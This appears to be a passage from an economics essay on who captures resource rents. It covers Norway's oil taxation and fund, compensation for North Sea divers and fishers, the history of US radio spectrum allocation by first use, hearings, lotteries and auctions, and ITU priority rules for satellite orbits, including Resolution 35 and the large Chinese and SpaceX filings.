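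Such a high tax rate need not discourage investment, because the state also bears about 78% of the costs. A project that costs 100 million and brings in 120 million earns the company a 20% return before tax. After tax, the company has spent 22 million and received 26.4 million, which is still a 20% return, ignoring the delay in some deductions. If a company has no profits from which to deduct the cost of a failed well, the state refunds the special-tax value of its loss. Norway has phased out royalties, which do not adjust to a company's costs.

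If the deductions are too large, the arrangement can reward companies for projects that lose money. In 2020, after the pandemic cut the price of oil, parliament temporarily let companies deduct 124% of their investments from the special tax, which was then 56%. This and the ordinary deduction together covered about 91% of a project's cost, while the state still took only 78% of the income. A project that cost 100 million and earned 95 million would have lost 5 million before tax, but the company would have paid about 9 million of the cost and kept about 21 million of the income. Parliament later reduced the extra deduction.

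### Saving the rent

Parliament created the oil fund in 1990. The state pays its oil income into the fund and withdraws money each year to cover the gap between its other income and its spending. Under a rule adopted in 2001, withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected real return, which the government first put at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political guideline that allows more spending in a recession. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Enighet om revidert* reports that the revised budget for 2026 stayed within the guideline.

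At the fund's September value, 3% is about 660 billion kroner a year. *The government's revenues*, on Norskpetroleum.no, puts expected petroleum taxes for 2026 at 291.5 billion, less than half as much. *Key figures*, from Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of the central bank that runs the fund, gives an average real return of 4.3% a year from 1998 to 2025. If that continued, the state could spend 3% every year and the fund would still grow.

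The fund invests only abroad, to keep the Norwegian economy from overheating. If the state spent all its oil income at home as it arrived, it would push up wages and the value of the krone, and other exporters would struggle to compete. But investing abroad ties public spending to foreign stock markets. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's value fell by 670 billion kroner, about as much as the state can withdraw in a year.

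Norway shares the rent through public services and lower taxes, while Alaska sends its residents an annual payment from its oil fund. The Norwegian method leaves more to parliament's judgment, but it also benefits people born after companies pumped the oil. It does nothing for people in other countries harmed by the climate change that burning the oil helps cause.

### The divers

The early oil fields depended on divers to install and repair equipment on the seabed. On long jobs, they lived for days or weeks in a pressurised chamber on a ship and travelled to work in a diving bell. Afterwards the crew had to reduce the pressure slowly, because a rapid drop can cause gas bubbles in the body that injure the brain and spine.

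Each diving company had its own decompression tables, which set how slowly divers returned to surface pressure. A faster table saved money, and companies kept theirs secret from competitors. In 1984 the Norwegian regulator found that the slowest table for a dive to 1,000 feet took almost a week longer than the fastest. The fastest was quicker than a schedule that some companies used only in serious emergencies.

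Between 350 and 400 divers with permanent ties to Norway worked in the industry from 1965 to 1990. A government commission reported in 2002 that about three-quarters had suffered diving accidents or disorders, and one in five had lost consciousness during a dive. Most said they were in satisfactory health, but almost a fifth were disabled.

The commission thought the state should be legally liable. The government disagreed, but accepted what the Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion's *The pioneer divers* (2008) calls a moral and political responsibility, partly because the state owned the oil and earned so much from it. In 2004 it began offering divers up to about 2.5 million kroner each. Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the state, although it owned the oil and collected the rent, was not liable for the divers' injuries because it had neither employed them nor run the operations.

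Seven divers took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Case of Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the court found by five votes to two that Norway had violated their right to respect for private life. Officials had let diving companies treat their decompression tables as business secrets and had not made sure that divers knew how much the tables differed. The court rejected the divers' wider complaints, finding that Norway had otherwise made considerable efforts to protect them.

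The court awarded each of the seven only €8,000, but its ruling strengthened the divers' position. In 2014 parliament offered about 2.2 million kroner more to each diver who had qualified under the earlier scheme. The government first proposed the extra money in *Dignified resolution of the Pioneer diver case* (2014), which made payment conditional on divers ending any legal action.

Other workers are still seeking compensation. In 1980 the Alexander Kielland platform capsized and killed 123 people. Forty-five years later, a member of parliament complained that the victims had not received a single krone in compensation, according to Petro.no's *45 år siden Kielland*. In December 2025 parliament approved a compensation scheme for oil workers made ill by chemicals in the industry's early years. By November 2026 officials had rejected 70% of the "oil pioneers" who applied, according to ABC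 Nyheter's *Sju av ti oljepionerer har fått avslag på erstatning* (2026).

### Fishing grounds

Fishing crews used the North Sea, though nobody was using the rock beneath it. Platforms closed off parts of their fishing grounds, and debris tore their nets. Seismic surveys can also drive fish away. In a Barents Sea experiment published in 1996, Arill Engås and colleagues fished for cod and haddock before, during and after an air-gun survey. Trawl catches fell by about half on average and had not recovered five days after the survey ended.

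Unlike many English commoners, Norwegian fishing crews had strong political influence. The law requires the state to compensate them when oil operations take over a fishing ground, and makes oil companies pay for damage from pollution and debris even when the companies are not at fault. The state also kept waters north of 62° closed to drilling until 1979, partly to protect fishing, and has still not opened the cod spawning grounds around the Lofoten islands. These protections cost the state some oil revenue, which it could afford because it had plenty of other places to drill.

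### Why Britain kept less

Britain had similar oil on its side of the North Sea, a capable government and companies competing for its licences. It set up a state oil company in the 1970s but sold most of it in the 1980s. Companies paid only ordinary company tax, at about 30%, on fields approved from 1993, until Britain added a 10% surcharge in 2002. By mid-2014 the marginal rate had reached 62%, or 81% for older fields. Oilfield Technology reports that Britain then cut those rates to 50% and 67.5%. Britain raised the main rate to 78% in 2024, when output was about a quarter of its 1999 peak. It mostly spent the revenue as it came in and never built a national fund.

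David Manley and Keith Myers estimated in 2015 that Britain may have missed out on about £400 billion by collecting less from its oil than Norway did. Policy does not explain the whole gap, because Norway's fields were larger and cheaper to run on average, and it sold more of its oil after prices rose in the 2000s. Some of Norway's income is also a return on state investment, not rent. But Britain chose to tax its oil lightly for years, so a capable state and competing companies do not guarantee that the public keeps the rent.

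A government without good auditors would struggle to copy Norway's tax on oil profits and may collect more from a simple royalty. Companies can shrink their taxable profit by exaggerating costs or by selling oil cheaply to their own subsidiaries. Norway counters the cheap sales by setting official prices for taxing oil. Disputed borders would also have made companies reluctant to drill off Norway, and fair compensation would have cost more if many people had already been using the area.

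Competition among the companies mattered just as much. If an oil field would yield a rent of 100 when developed by the best company and 60 when developed by the second-best, the state can get about 60 by playing them against each other, and the best company can keep up to 40, the value of its lead. Norway faced several companies with similar skills, and it built up another, Statoil. If only one company had been able to drill in the North Sea, Norway's main alternative to a deal with it would have been to leave the oil in the ground until others caught up. Waiting would have cost little unless the price of oil fell in the meantime.

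## The radio spectrum

Norway settled who owned its seabed before any company drilled there, but American broadcasters were on the air for years before the government decided what, if anything, they owned. The United States has allocated radio frequencies by first possession, political grant, lottery and auction, so its history shows how four methods work for the same resource in the same country.

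### Why two stations can't share a frequency

Radio waves carry broadcasts, phone calls, Wi-Fi and radar. A wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls in a second, and the spectrum is the range of usable frequencies. A station at 100 megahertz (MHz) sends waves that rise and fall 100 million times a second, and a receiver picks up the station by tuning to that frequency. If two nearby transmitters use the same frequency, their signals overlap and the receiver may be unable to recover either one, a problem called interference.

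Using spectrum does not wear it out, and a frequency is free again as soon as a station signs off. But room to transmit at a particular place and time is scarce. Low frequencies travel farther and pass through walls more easily, while high ones leave space for wider channels.

Wider channels are valuable because they carry more data. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that a channel can carry at most *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second, where *B* is its width in hertz, *S* is the signal power and *N* is the noise power. A 10 MHz channel with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise can therefore carry up to 40 million bits a second. To carry twice as much, an operator can double both the channel's width and the signal power, or keep the same channel and use 17 times the power. If a rival's signal arrives on the original channel at equal strength, the limit drops from 40 million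 bits a second to about 9.5 million.

### First use, 1920 to 1926

Regular broadcasting began in the United States in 1920, and within about two years there were more than 500 stations. A 1912 law required each station to have a licence from the Commerce Department but did not let the department refuse one. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, mostly let stations keep the channels they were using. Owners registered their channels with the department and could easily buy and sell them, according to the Hoover Institution, which Hoover founded.

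By late 1925 every channel was full, and Hoover stopped assigning them to newcomers. Zenith, a radio manufacturer whose Chicago station had only two hours a week, moved the station to a frequency reserved for Canada. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that Hoover could not stop Zenith. Hoover did not appeal, and he announced that he would no longer police the airwaves. By the following February, about 200 new stations had started, and many old ones had changed frequency or raised their power.

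One of the stations that moved belonged to the Oak Leaves company in a Chicago suburb. Its new frequency was close to that of WGN, the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, and the *Tribune* sued. In November 1926 an Illinois judge ordered Oak Leaves to stay at least 50 kilohertz from WGN's frequency. He reasoned partly from western water law, under which the first person to use a stream has the better right to it, and held that WGN had earned a similar priority.

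In December 1926, Congress blocked private ownership of frequencies by requiring stations to sign away any ownership claim before they could get a licence. The Radio Act of February 1927 then put the airwaves under a new Federal Radio Commission, which was to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

The Supreme Court wrote in 1969 that leaving frequencies to the private sector before 1927 had produced chaos. Reason (2024), a libertarian magazine, argues that the first-come rule had worked until Hoover stopped enforcing it, and notes that the new commission itself described 1921 to 1926 as years of orderly development. But the engineer Charles Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, calls it a myth that property rights would have worked better than the 1927 system.

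Oak Leaves shows that a court could settle a dispute between nearby stations. But AM signals travel hundreds of miles at night, and an Illinois judge could do little about a station in Texas. A national system of first possession would have needed federal courts or a federal registry to enforce it.

### Who gained from the Radio Act

In 1928 the commission moved most stations to new frequencies or hours. It reserved 40 channels so that a single powerful station could use each one at night. It favoured stations with good equipment and programmes for a general audience over what it called propaganda stations, such as those churches and unions ran to spread their views. Commercial stations met this test more easily. College stations often ended up with weak transmitters or daytime hours, and had to pay for lawyers when a commercial station applied for the rest of their time.

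Schools and colleges obtained 202 broadcasting licences between 1921 and 1936, but only 38 were still in use at the start of 1937. Many of those stations had closed before 1928 because their colleges ran short of money or interest, so the commission was not responsible for the whole decline. The historian Robert McChesney found that by 1934 nonprofit stations had only about 2% of airtime. That year the Senate voted 42 to 23 against reserving a quarter of the channels for them.

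The economist Thomas Hazlett argues that the large commercial stations wanted this outcome because they sought to limit competition. Their lobby, the National Association of Broadcasters, promoted the "public interest" test. Hazlett also thinks that Hoover let order collapse in 1926 to force Congress to act. The Hoover Institution notes that Hazlett quotes Hoover's memoirs, in which Hoover complained that the success of the voluntary system had made it hard to get a law passed.

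Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, compares this account with the views that Congress made a mistake and that it was serving the public. Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in 1934, after watching it operate for seven years, which makes a simple mistake unlikely. The re-enactment is weaker evidence about motive, since a Congress that sincerely liked commercial radio would have done the same. Hoover's supposed plan is harder to establish, because a court really had told him he lacked the power. The evidence that the established stations gained is much clearer. They paid nothing for their licences, kept them through almost automatic renewals and could sell them along with the station.

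The 1934 act replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which held hearings to choose among rival applicants. Applicants with influence had an advantage. Lady Bird Johnson, whose husband Lyndon was then a congressman, bought a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas, in 1943, and the FCC soon let it broadcast longer hours at higher power. The family later owned the city's only television station for years.

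### Cellular licences by lottery

Hearings were too slow for awarding mobile phone licences. In the early 1980s the FCC created two cellular licences for each city and rural area, and gave one to a local phone company. It held hearings for the other licence in the 30 largest cities, and some applications ran to more than a thousand pages. Congress had allowed lotteries in 1981, and the FCC used them to award the second licence in the remaining areas.

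The licence lotteries encouraged people to apply just for the chance of winning. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million and an application costs $1,000 to prepare. It is worth applying until there are 10,000 applicants, who together will have spent the licence's full value on applications. Something like this happened in the 1980s, when firms sold ready-made applications to people with no plan to run a phone network, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications.

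Winners often sold their licences quickly. In 1989 a group that had won the licence for Cape Cod in Massachusetts sold it to the phone company Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. The Commerce Department later estimated that the cellular licences the government had given away in the 1980s were worth $46 billion. Resale brought most of them to companies that would use them, but the public received none of the money from the sales, and the companies spent years assembling national networks from hundreds of local licences.

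### Coase and the auctions

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase had proposed selling licences, building on a 1951 article by a law student, Leo Herzel. Officials believed that the government had to ration frequencies because they were scarce. Coase answered that land and labour are scarce too, and that people allocate those by price. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) reprints a passage in which he asks why a commission should decide whether a frequency goes to the police, a taxi firm or an oil company looking for deposits.

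Coase also argued that clear rights would let users settle interference by bargaining. Suppose a taxi firm could earn $150 a day from a channel, but its signals would cost a neighbouring station $100 a day. If the station has the right to silence the taxis, the firm can pay it between $100 and $150 a day for permission to transmit. If the taxi firm has the right to transmit, the station won't pay the $150 or more a day needed to stop it. The taxis use the channel in both cases, provided that bargaining is cheap. But the first assignment decides who gets paid, which is why broadcasters cared so much about it.

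When Coase presented the idea, one FCC commissioner asked whether it was all a big joke. Industry also opposed it, according to *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009). Congress did not allow auctions until 1993, and even then it excluded radio and television licences, as Hazlett points out in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*. He attributes the delay partly to regulators' interest in keeping influence over broadcasters.

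In New Zealand's first spectrum auctions, around 1990, the highest bidder paid only the second-highest bid. With few competitors and no minimum price, this rule let one firm that had bid NZ$100,000 pay NZ$6. The FCC later hired economists to help design its own auctions. In July 1994 it offered ten national paging licences at once, over many rounds, so that bidders could watch prices and switch from one licence to another. The sale raised $617 million.

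The FCC made its own mistake in 1996 by letting small companies pay for licences in instalments. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt. The FCC cancelled NextWave's licences and sold them again, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred the cancellation. Much of the spectrum lay idle in the meantime. Even so, by 2023 auctions had raised more than $230 billion for the government, while the lotteries had raised almost nothing.

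### From a cap to a screen

A company may bid for a licence because it will use the spectrum well, or because it wants to keep the spectrum from a rival. In 1994 the FCC therefore capped each company's holdings at 45 MHz of the main mobile spectrum in an area. It later raised the cap in rural areas, and removed it altogether in 2003.

The FCC now uses a screen, which means officials look more closely at any purchase that would give a company about a third of the suitable spectrum in a local market, currently 385 MHz, but can still approve it. The cap was easier to enforce and made it harder for a few companies to divide the market. The screen lets a growing network buy the capacity it needs, but leaves more to the judgment of whoever runs the FCC. The number of national carriers fell from four to three when T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020.

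The auction that ended in June 2026 was the FCC's first in four years, because Congress had let the agency's authority to hold auctions lapse in 2023. Neenan (2026), in *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, reports that Congress had permitted this one sale separately. Congress has since restored the general authority and told the FCC to sell at least 800 MHz by 2034. Seven of the 17 qualified bidders won licences, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction* lists what each winner paid.

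| Winner | Licences | Winning bids | Share of total bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 82 | $3,162 million | 88.5% |
| T-Mobile | 102 | $278 million | 7.8% |
| AT&T | 10 | $121 million | 3.4% |
| SpaceX | 2 | $8.5 million | 0.2% |
| Three small companies | 4 | $3.4 million | 0.1% |

The three national carriers thus accounted for more than 99% of the money. An established network can usually earn more from extra spectrum than a newcomer can, so it can afford to bid more.

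### Māori and tribal claims

New Zealand's early sales led to a dispute over who was entitled to sell. In the Māori text of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, the Crown guaranteed chiefs authority over their *taonga*, or treasures. In 1990, claimants argued that the Māori language was such a treasure and needed airtime to survive. They later claimed that Māori had a right to a share of the spectrum itself. The government replied that nobody in 1840 had known radio waves existed.

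In 1999 a majority of New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims under the Treaty of Waitangi, sided with the claimants and recommended halting an auction of mobile frequencies. The government held the auction anyway, but gave a Māori trust NZ$5 million and the right to buy one block of frequencies at a discount. The trust's investment company helped start 2degrees, which became the country's third mobile network in 2009.

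In February 2022 the government agreed to give Māori 20% of future national allocations of commercial spectrum free of charge, and to support a permanent Māori body to manage it. The agreement did not settle whether the treaty makes Māori owners of the spectrum. Unlike the Sioux in the Black Hills, Māori were not prior users of the resource. They argued that a people who had never given up authority over their country should share in any resource there that technology later made valuable.

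In the United States, the FCC let federally recognised tribes apply for spectrum before auctioning it. For seven months in 2020, they could apply for free licences to unassigned frequencies around 2.5 gigahertz over their rural land. More than 400 applied, and the FCC granted most of the applications. The tribes had to build networks by set dates or lose the licences. When the FCC auctioned the remaining frequencies in 2022, T-Mobile won about 90% of the licences. It was already leasing much of the rest of the band from schools, which had received it to broadcast lessons.

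### SpaceX and the EchoStar licences

EchoStar, a satellite television company, had become one of the largest holders of lightly used spectrum in the country. Its subsidiary Dish had promised in 2019 to build a fourth national mobile network, which helped win approval for T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint. Under a diligence rule, EchoStar would automatically lose its licence for any area where its network did not reach 70% or 75% of the people by 2025.

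EchoStar obtained one extension and asked for others. In 2025 SpaceX complained to the FCC that Dish "barely uses" the spectrum. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, then threatened to revoke the licences (Ars Technica, *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum*, 2026). EchoStar instead agreed to sell about 65 MHz to SpaceX and 50 MHz to AT&T. The FCC (2026) approved both sales in May 2026 and put their combined value at more than $40 billion.

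An association of rural carriers wanted the FCC to take back EchoStar's spectrum and auction it. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), the FCC refused, reasoning that the licences were still active and that no rule barred the sale of unbuilt ones. An auction would have brought the money to the public, though a lawsuit like NextWave's could have kept the spectrum idle for years. EchoStar had bought many of its licences and spent heavily on its network, so the price was not all profit. Still, it received billions of dollars for its licences without finishing the network, which weakens the warning to others who hold rights to a resource without developing it. Tower owners and builders said that EchoStar was refusing to pay them for work on the abandoned network, and the FCC made it set aside $2.4 billion for such payment claims.

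SpaceX wants the spectrum to connect ordinary phones directly to its satellites. The FCC waived the old requirement to build towers and set new deadlines of 30 November 2029, 2031 and 2036. By the final deadline, SpaceX must offer a good outdoor signal 90% of the time across 90% of each licence area, or lose the licence for that area. If it misses the earlier targets, the final deadline moves up to three years earlier. Satellite companies first received rights to part of this spectrum more than 25 years ago, and SpaceX has until late 2036 to use it fully.

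The purchase was well below the level that would trigger the screen, since SpaceX will hold at most 75 MHz in any market. The FCC expects SpaceX to compete with the three national carriers. But the screen covers only spectrum, and SpaceX's main advantage is that it builds and launches its own satellites. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX Request for 15,000 Direct-to-Device Satellites*, reports that the FCC approved 15,000 more of them for phone service in October 2026. Baldock (2026), in *FCC accepts SpaceX application to acquire 800MHz spectrum*, describes a further purchase that the FCC opened for comment in November. To offer the service abroad, SpaceX also needs national approvals and satellite filings at the International Telecommunication Union.

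The next large auction shows how well prior users can do when they hold licences. It will begin on 27 April 2027 and offer 160 MHz that satellite companies now use. *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule* (Neenan, 2026) reports that those companies and other users estimate moving will cost $4.33 billion. The FCC's order allocates $5.6 billion to the satellite operator SES and $504 million to its competitor Eutelsat (SatNews, *FCC Approves Upper C-Band Order*, 2026). By contrast, English villagers who had gathered fuel on a common without any such legal right usually got nothing.

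### Does sharing software make exclusive rights unnecessary?

Some spectrum has no exclusive owner. In 1985 the FCC let anyone transmit at low power in a few bands without a licence, and Wi-Fi later developed in those bands. Open access works tolerably well for Wi-Fi because the signals fade within a short distance and the devices wait for a gap before they transmit.

Software can extend sharing to stronger signals. Since 2020 three groups of users have shared a 150 MHz band around 3.6 gigahertz in the United States. Navy radar has first priority. Companies that bought county licences, for a total of $4.6 billion in 2020, have second priority. Anyone else may use the remaining spectrum for free. Each transmitter reports its location to an automated system, which assigns it a channel and a power limit. When sensors on the coast detect a radar, the system moves other users off the frequencies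 it needs. Free users can also occupy a licensed channel wherever its holder isn't transmitting, so the system works like a diligence rule that applies hour by hour. By January 2023 the system was managing about 128,000 transmitters, most of which used only the free tier.

Supporters of sharing argue that exclusive licences leave too much spectrum idle. Engineers who measured the airwaves in Chicago in 2005 found signals in only about 17% of the spectrum below 3 gigahertz. Artificial intelligence may make the gaps easier to use. From 2017 to 2019 the US military research agency DARPA held a contest in which networks of AI-controlled radios had to share a band with no channels assigned in advance. The scoring rewarded each team for keeping both its own network and the weakest one working.

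The Chicago figure overstates how much spectrum is available. A sensor can miss a faint satellite signal, and it can't detect a radio telescope, which only receives signals. A hill may also block the sensor from a transmission that other receivers can pick up. Some uses leave few gaps. The FCC concluded that satellites and ground towers cannot serve the same place on the same frequencies at the same time, which is why SpaceX wanted exclusive rights.

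Exclusive rights also encourage investment, because a carrier will hesitate to build thousands of towers if other users might crowd its channel. In 2021 carriers bid $81 billion for 280 MHz of exclusive spectrum, or about $290 million per megahertz. The county licences in the shared band had sold for about $65 million per megahertz. The shared band's lower power limits account for part of the difference. Its licence prices also leave out its value to the farms, factories and warehouses that use the free tier without having to bid.

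Spectrum-sharing software therefore weakens the case for letting a holder exclude others from spectrum it isn't using, especially where signals travel only a short distance. It weakens the case for giving somebody priority much less. A carrier has little reason to rent idle frequencies to a company that may take its customers, even though software makes short rentals easy to arrange and Coase might have expected exclusive holders to offer them. Under an automated rule, that company can use the frequencies without the carrier's consent.

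## Satellite orbits

SpaceX pays nobody for the orbits its satellites fly in, though it agreed to pay EchoStar billions of dollars for phone spectrum. Governments agreed in 1967 that no country may appropriate outer space, so nobody can own an orbit. An operator can still occupy one before its rivals do and gain priority in using its radio frequencies there. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, keeps the register of those priorities.

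### What makes an orbit scarce

A satellite about 36,000 km above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth. Because the Earth turns at the same rate, the satellite appears to hang still, and a television dish can point at it without moving. This geostationary orbit is a single ring about 265,000 km around, with plenty of physical room. But a dish also picks up signals from satellites close to the one it is aimed at, so satellites that serve the same area on the same frequencies usually stay about 2° apart, or nearly 1,500 km. At that spacing the ring has about 180 positions, and a position over the Pacific is worth much less than one over Europe.

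Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a geostationary satellite and back down, but less than five thousandths of a second by way of one at 550 km. However, a low satellite crosses the sky in minutes, so continuous service takes hundreds or thousands of them. Radio interference and collisions limit their number. Any two circular orbits at the same altitude cross at two points unless they lie in the same plane, and satellites in low orbit travel at about 7.5 km a second. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one about 790 km up, producing around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track.

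Dawn-dusk orbits are a small part of low orbit. A satellite in one follows the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time, so its solar panels are in sunlight almost constantly. The Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns an orbit's plane, and at a tilt of roughly 98° the plane turns once a year, which keeps it facing the Sun. Only one tilt works at each altitude, so these orbits form a stack of thin rings. Radar satellites and NASA's SPHEREx telescope already use some of them. Demand for AI computing has made the rest newly viable, because data centres need a lot of power.

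### How a filing gains priority

Only governments can file at the ITU, so a company needs a country to file for it. The government sends a technical description of the planned satellites, including their orbits and frequencies. The date the ITU receives the request for coordination determines the filing's place in the queue. Later filers must seek agreement with earlier filers whose signals their satellites could interfere with.

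The country then has seven years to put a satellite into position and operate it for 90 days. After that, the ITU can enter the frequencies in its master register, and later users must protect them from interference. The country pays a processing fee but no rent, and it can keep its priority for decades by replacing old satellites.

This is a first-possession rule in which a filing counts as possession for the first seven years. But the ITU cannot fine anyone or switch off a satellite, so it relies on governments to respect the order of filing. Priority is also weaker in low orbit than in geostationary orbit. The holder of a geostationary position can keep others from using its frequencies nearby, whereas two low-orbit systems can use the same frequencies at the same altitude if they agree on what to do when their satellites line up in the sky.

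### The Bogotá Declaration and Tonga's filings

In the 1970s a few rich countries and international organisations operated most geostationary satellites. Governments in poorer countries feared that the good positions would be gone before they could afford a satellite. On 3 December 1976 eight equatorial states, among them Colombia, Indonesia and Kenya, signed the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territories. They wanted anyone placing a satellite there to ask permission first. They said the parts above the high seas were the common heritage of mankind.

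The declaration's legal argument was that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity, which made it a natural resource of the countries beneath it and not part of outer space. Other governments answered that the gravity of the whole Earth keeps a satellite in orbit, and that the 1967 ban covered the orbit. Accepting the argument would also have given a monopoly to countries that happened to lie on the equator and nothing to Bolivia or Nepal, which were no better able to launch satellites.

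No operator began asking for permission, but the campaign did influence the ITU's treaty. Governments amended it in 1982 to mention "the geographical situation of particular countries". Colombia's 1991 constitution still lists a segment of the orbit as part of the country, subject to international law.

Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, instead used the first-come, first-served queue. From 1988 it filed for 16 geostationary positions, though it had no satellites. It filed through a private company linked to the royal family, and the company planned to rent the positions to foreign operators. Intelsat, the international organisation that then ran much of the world's satellite traffic, complained that Tonga was speculating. Tonga gave up all but six of its claims.

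These claims existed only on paper, but the established operators who criticized them were not neutral, since they had obtained their own positions for free by the same procedure. Tonga's priority was also hard to enforce. In the early 1990s an Indonesian company moved a satellite into one of Tonga's positions, and the two countries had to negotiate a settlement.

In 1997 ITU members adopted a rule requiring a country to name its satellite's manufacturer and launch company. This made it harder to hold an orbital position without preparing a satellite, though a country could still file for far more positions than it would use.

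### A reserved position for every country

At conferences in 1985 and 1988, ITU members agreed to reserve at least one geostationary position for every country, with 800 MHz of spectrum in each direction. A country keeps its allotment whether or not it has a satellite. Earlier conferences had drawn up similar plans for satellite television.

Few countries have launched a satellite into their reserved position. A geostationary satellite can cost several hundred million dollars to build, launch and insure, and the plan gave most countries a beam that covered only their own territory. Most small countries found it cheaper to rent capacity from an operator that served a whole region. A reservation could matter little even to a country with a major satellite operator. The television plan of 1977 gave Luxembourg a position at 19° west, but the Luxembourg company SES launched its first satellite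 in 1988 to 19.2° east, a position obtained through the ordinary queue, and became one of the largest satellite operators in the world.

Reserved positions can also lose their value while they sit empty. Interference from satellites added nearby made many of the television reservations nearly useless, and in 2023 the ITU's members gave about 40 developing countries replacements. Still, the reservations place a fairly small burden on other users and give late arrivals something to bargain with. Low orbit has no such reservations, so a country that launches its first constellation there in 2045 will have lower priority than earlier entrants.

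### How Resolution 35 cuts back a filing

In low orbit, a country could once secure priority for a whole constellation by launching a single satellite. It could file for 5,000 satellites, launch one within seven years and keep its priority for the other 4,999 indefinitely.

Alexandra Falle, Ewan Wright, Aaron Boley and Michael Byers found in *One million (paper) satellites* (2023) that governments filed for more than a million satellites in over 300 systems between 2017 and 2022, when only about 7,000 satellites were working in orbit. One filing by Rwanda, for a system called Cinnamon-937, covered more than 300,000 of them. Falle and colleagues also noted that companies file through several countries at once, which makes it hard to tell how many separate projects exist. Many of the projects will never be built, but every filing adds to the work of coordinating later filings.

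Governments had already agreed in 2019 on a diligence rule, Resolution 35, for the main frequency bands that large constellations use. *Post-Deployment Regulation for Satellite Constellations* (2023) describes the rule's purpose as keeping filings reasonably close to what operators deploy. In the ITU's example of the penalty, a country has notified 1,500 satellites and must have deployed 150 by the first milestone. It has deployed only 100, so the ITU cuts the filing to ten times that number, or 1,000.

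| Time since filing | Satellites due | If the operator falls short | Due for a filing of 96,714 made in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 1 | Filing lapses | 1 by December 2032 |
| 9 years | 10% | Filing shrinks to ten times the number deployed | 9,671 by December 2034 |
| 12 years | 50% | Filing shrinks to twice the number deployed | 48,357 by December 2037 |
| 14 years | 100% | Filing shrinks to the number deployed | 96,714 by December 2039 |

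Some operators launch only as many satellites as the ITU's milestones require. ITU records from 2025 show that a British filing called THEO covered 882 satellites, of which 88 were required by the first milestone and exactly 88 were in orbit. The ITU publishes a running list of filings that shows whether each has met its milestones, so rivals can check.

Before governments agreed on the rule, India warned that long deadlines would let slow operators block systems "back in the queue" that were ready sooner. The adopted schedule leaves much of that problem in place, since an operator can still use one satellite to hold a place for 100,000 until the ninth year.

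### China's filings for 193,428 satellites

China tested the limits of the rule in the last week of December 2025, when it filed for two systems, CTC-1 and CTC-2, of 96,714 satellites each. At the time, China's two main broadband constellations had fewer than 300 satellites in orbit between them.

If the two filings need separate satellites, China must have 19,342 in orbit by December 2034 to keep both intact. That is nearly twice as many as SpaceX has today. China would then have to add about 77,000 more in three years. It is building reusable rockets and large satellite factories, so it may meet the first target, but the second would require launches on a scale no country has come close to.

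If China deployed 2,000 satellites for CTC-1 by 2034, the ITU would cut the filing from 96,714 satellites to 20,000. China would then be in the same position as if it had filed for 20,000 in 2025. Resolution 35 removes the excess without penalizing the operator for claiming it, so an operator that is unsure how many satellites it will need loses little by filing for too many. Until the cut, everyone who files after China must coordinate with all 96,714 satellites.

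A refundable deposit for each satellite would make exaggerated filings expensive. At $1,000 each, the two Chinese filings would have tied up $193 million. The deposit would also be harder on a start-up or a poor country than on China or SpaceX, unless small systems were exempt.

Deadlines have a further drawback in orbit, because an operator that rushes to launch satellites to meet a milestone adds to everyone's risk of a collision. A homesteader who rushed to plough his claim mostly risked his own money.

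### SpaceX's million data centres

SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres, a system it later named Starmind. The FCC approved the application on 25 November. The satellites would run AI models on solar power and exchange data, mainly by laser, with one another and with Starlink, SpaceX's broadband network. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that SpaceX already has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit.

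According to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX asked to be exempt from all deployment deadlines. FCC rules ordinarily gave operators six years to launch half of a system and nine to finish it. For Starmind, the FCC instead required one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the system by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). These deadlines fall 7, 9, 12 and 14 years after the approval, the same intervals as in Resolution 35.

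If SpaceX barely met its second-to-last deadline, it would have to launch 500,000 satellites in two years, or about 685 a day, to meet the last one. Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that Amazon, which is building a rival to Starlink, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan" and said it would take centuries. The FCC's chairman replied that Amazon was about to miss a deployment deadline of its own.

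Amazon also argued that the plan would shut out competitors. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that a project could hardly be both unrealistic and a threat to competition. But an unrealistic project can still threaten competition if its claim on paper keeps others out. The application gave SpaceX a better answer, since it sought no exclusive right to any orbit or frequency. SpaceX also said that Amazon had asked the FCC for years to keep Starlink satellites out of the altitudes Amazon planned to use.

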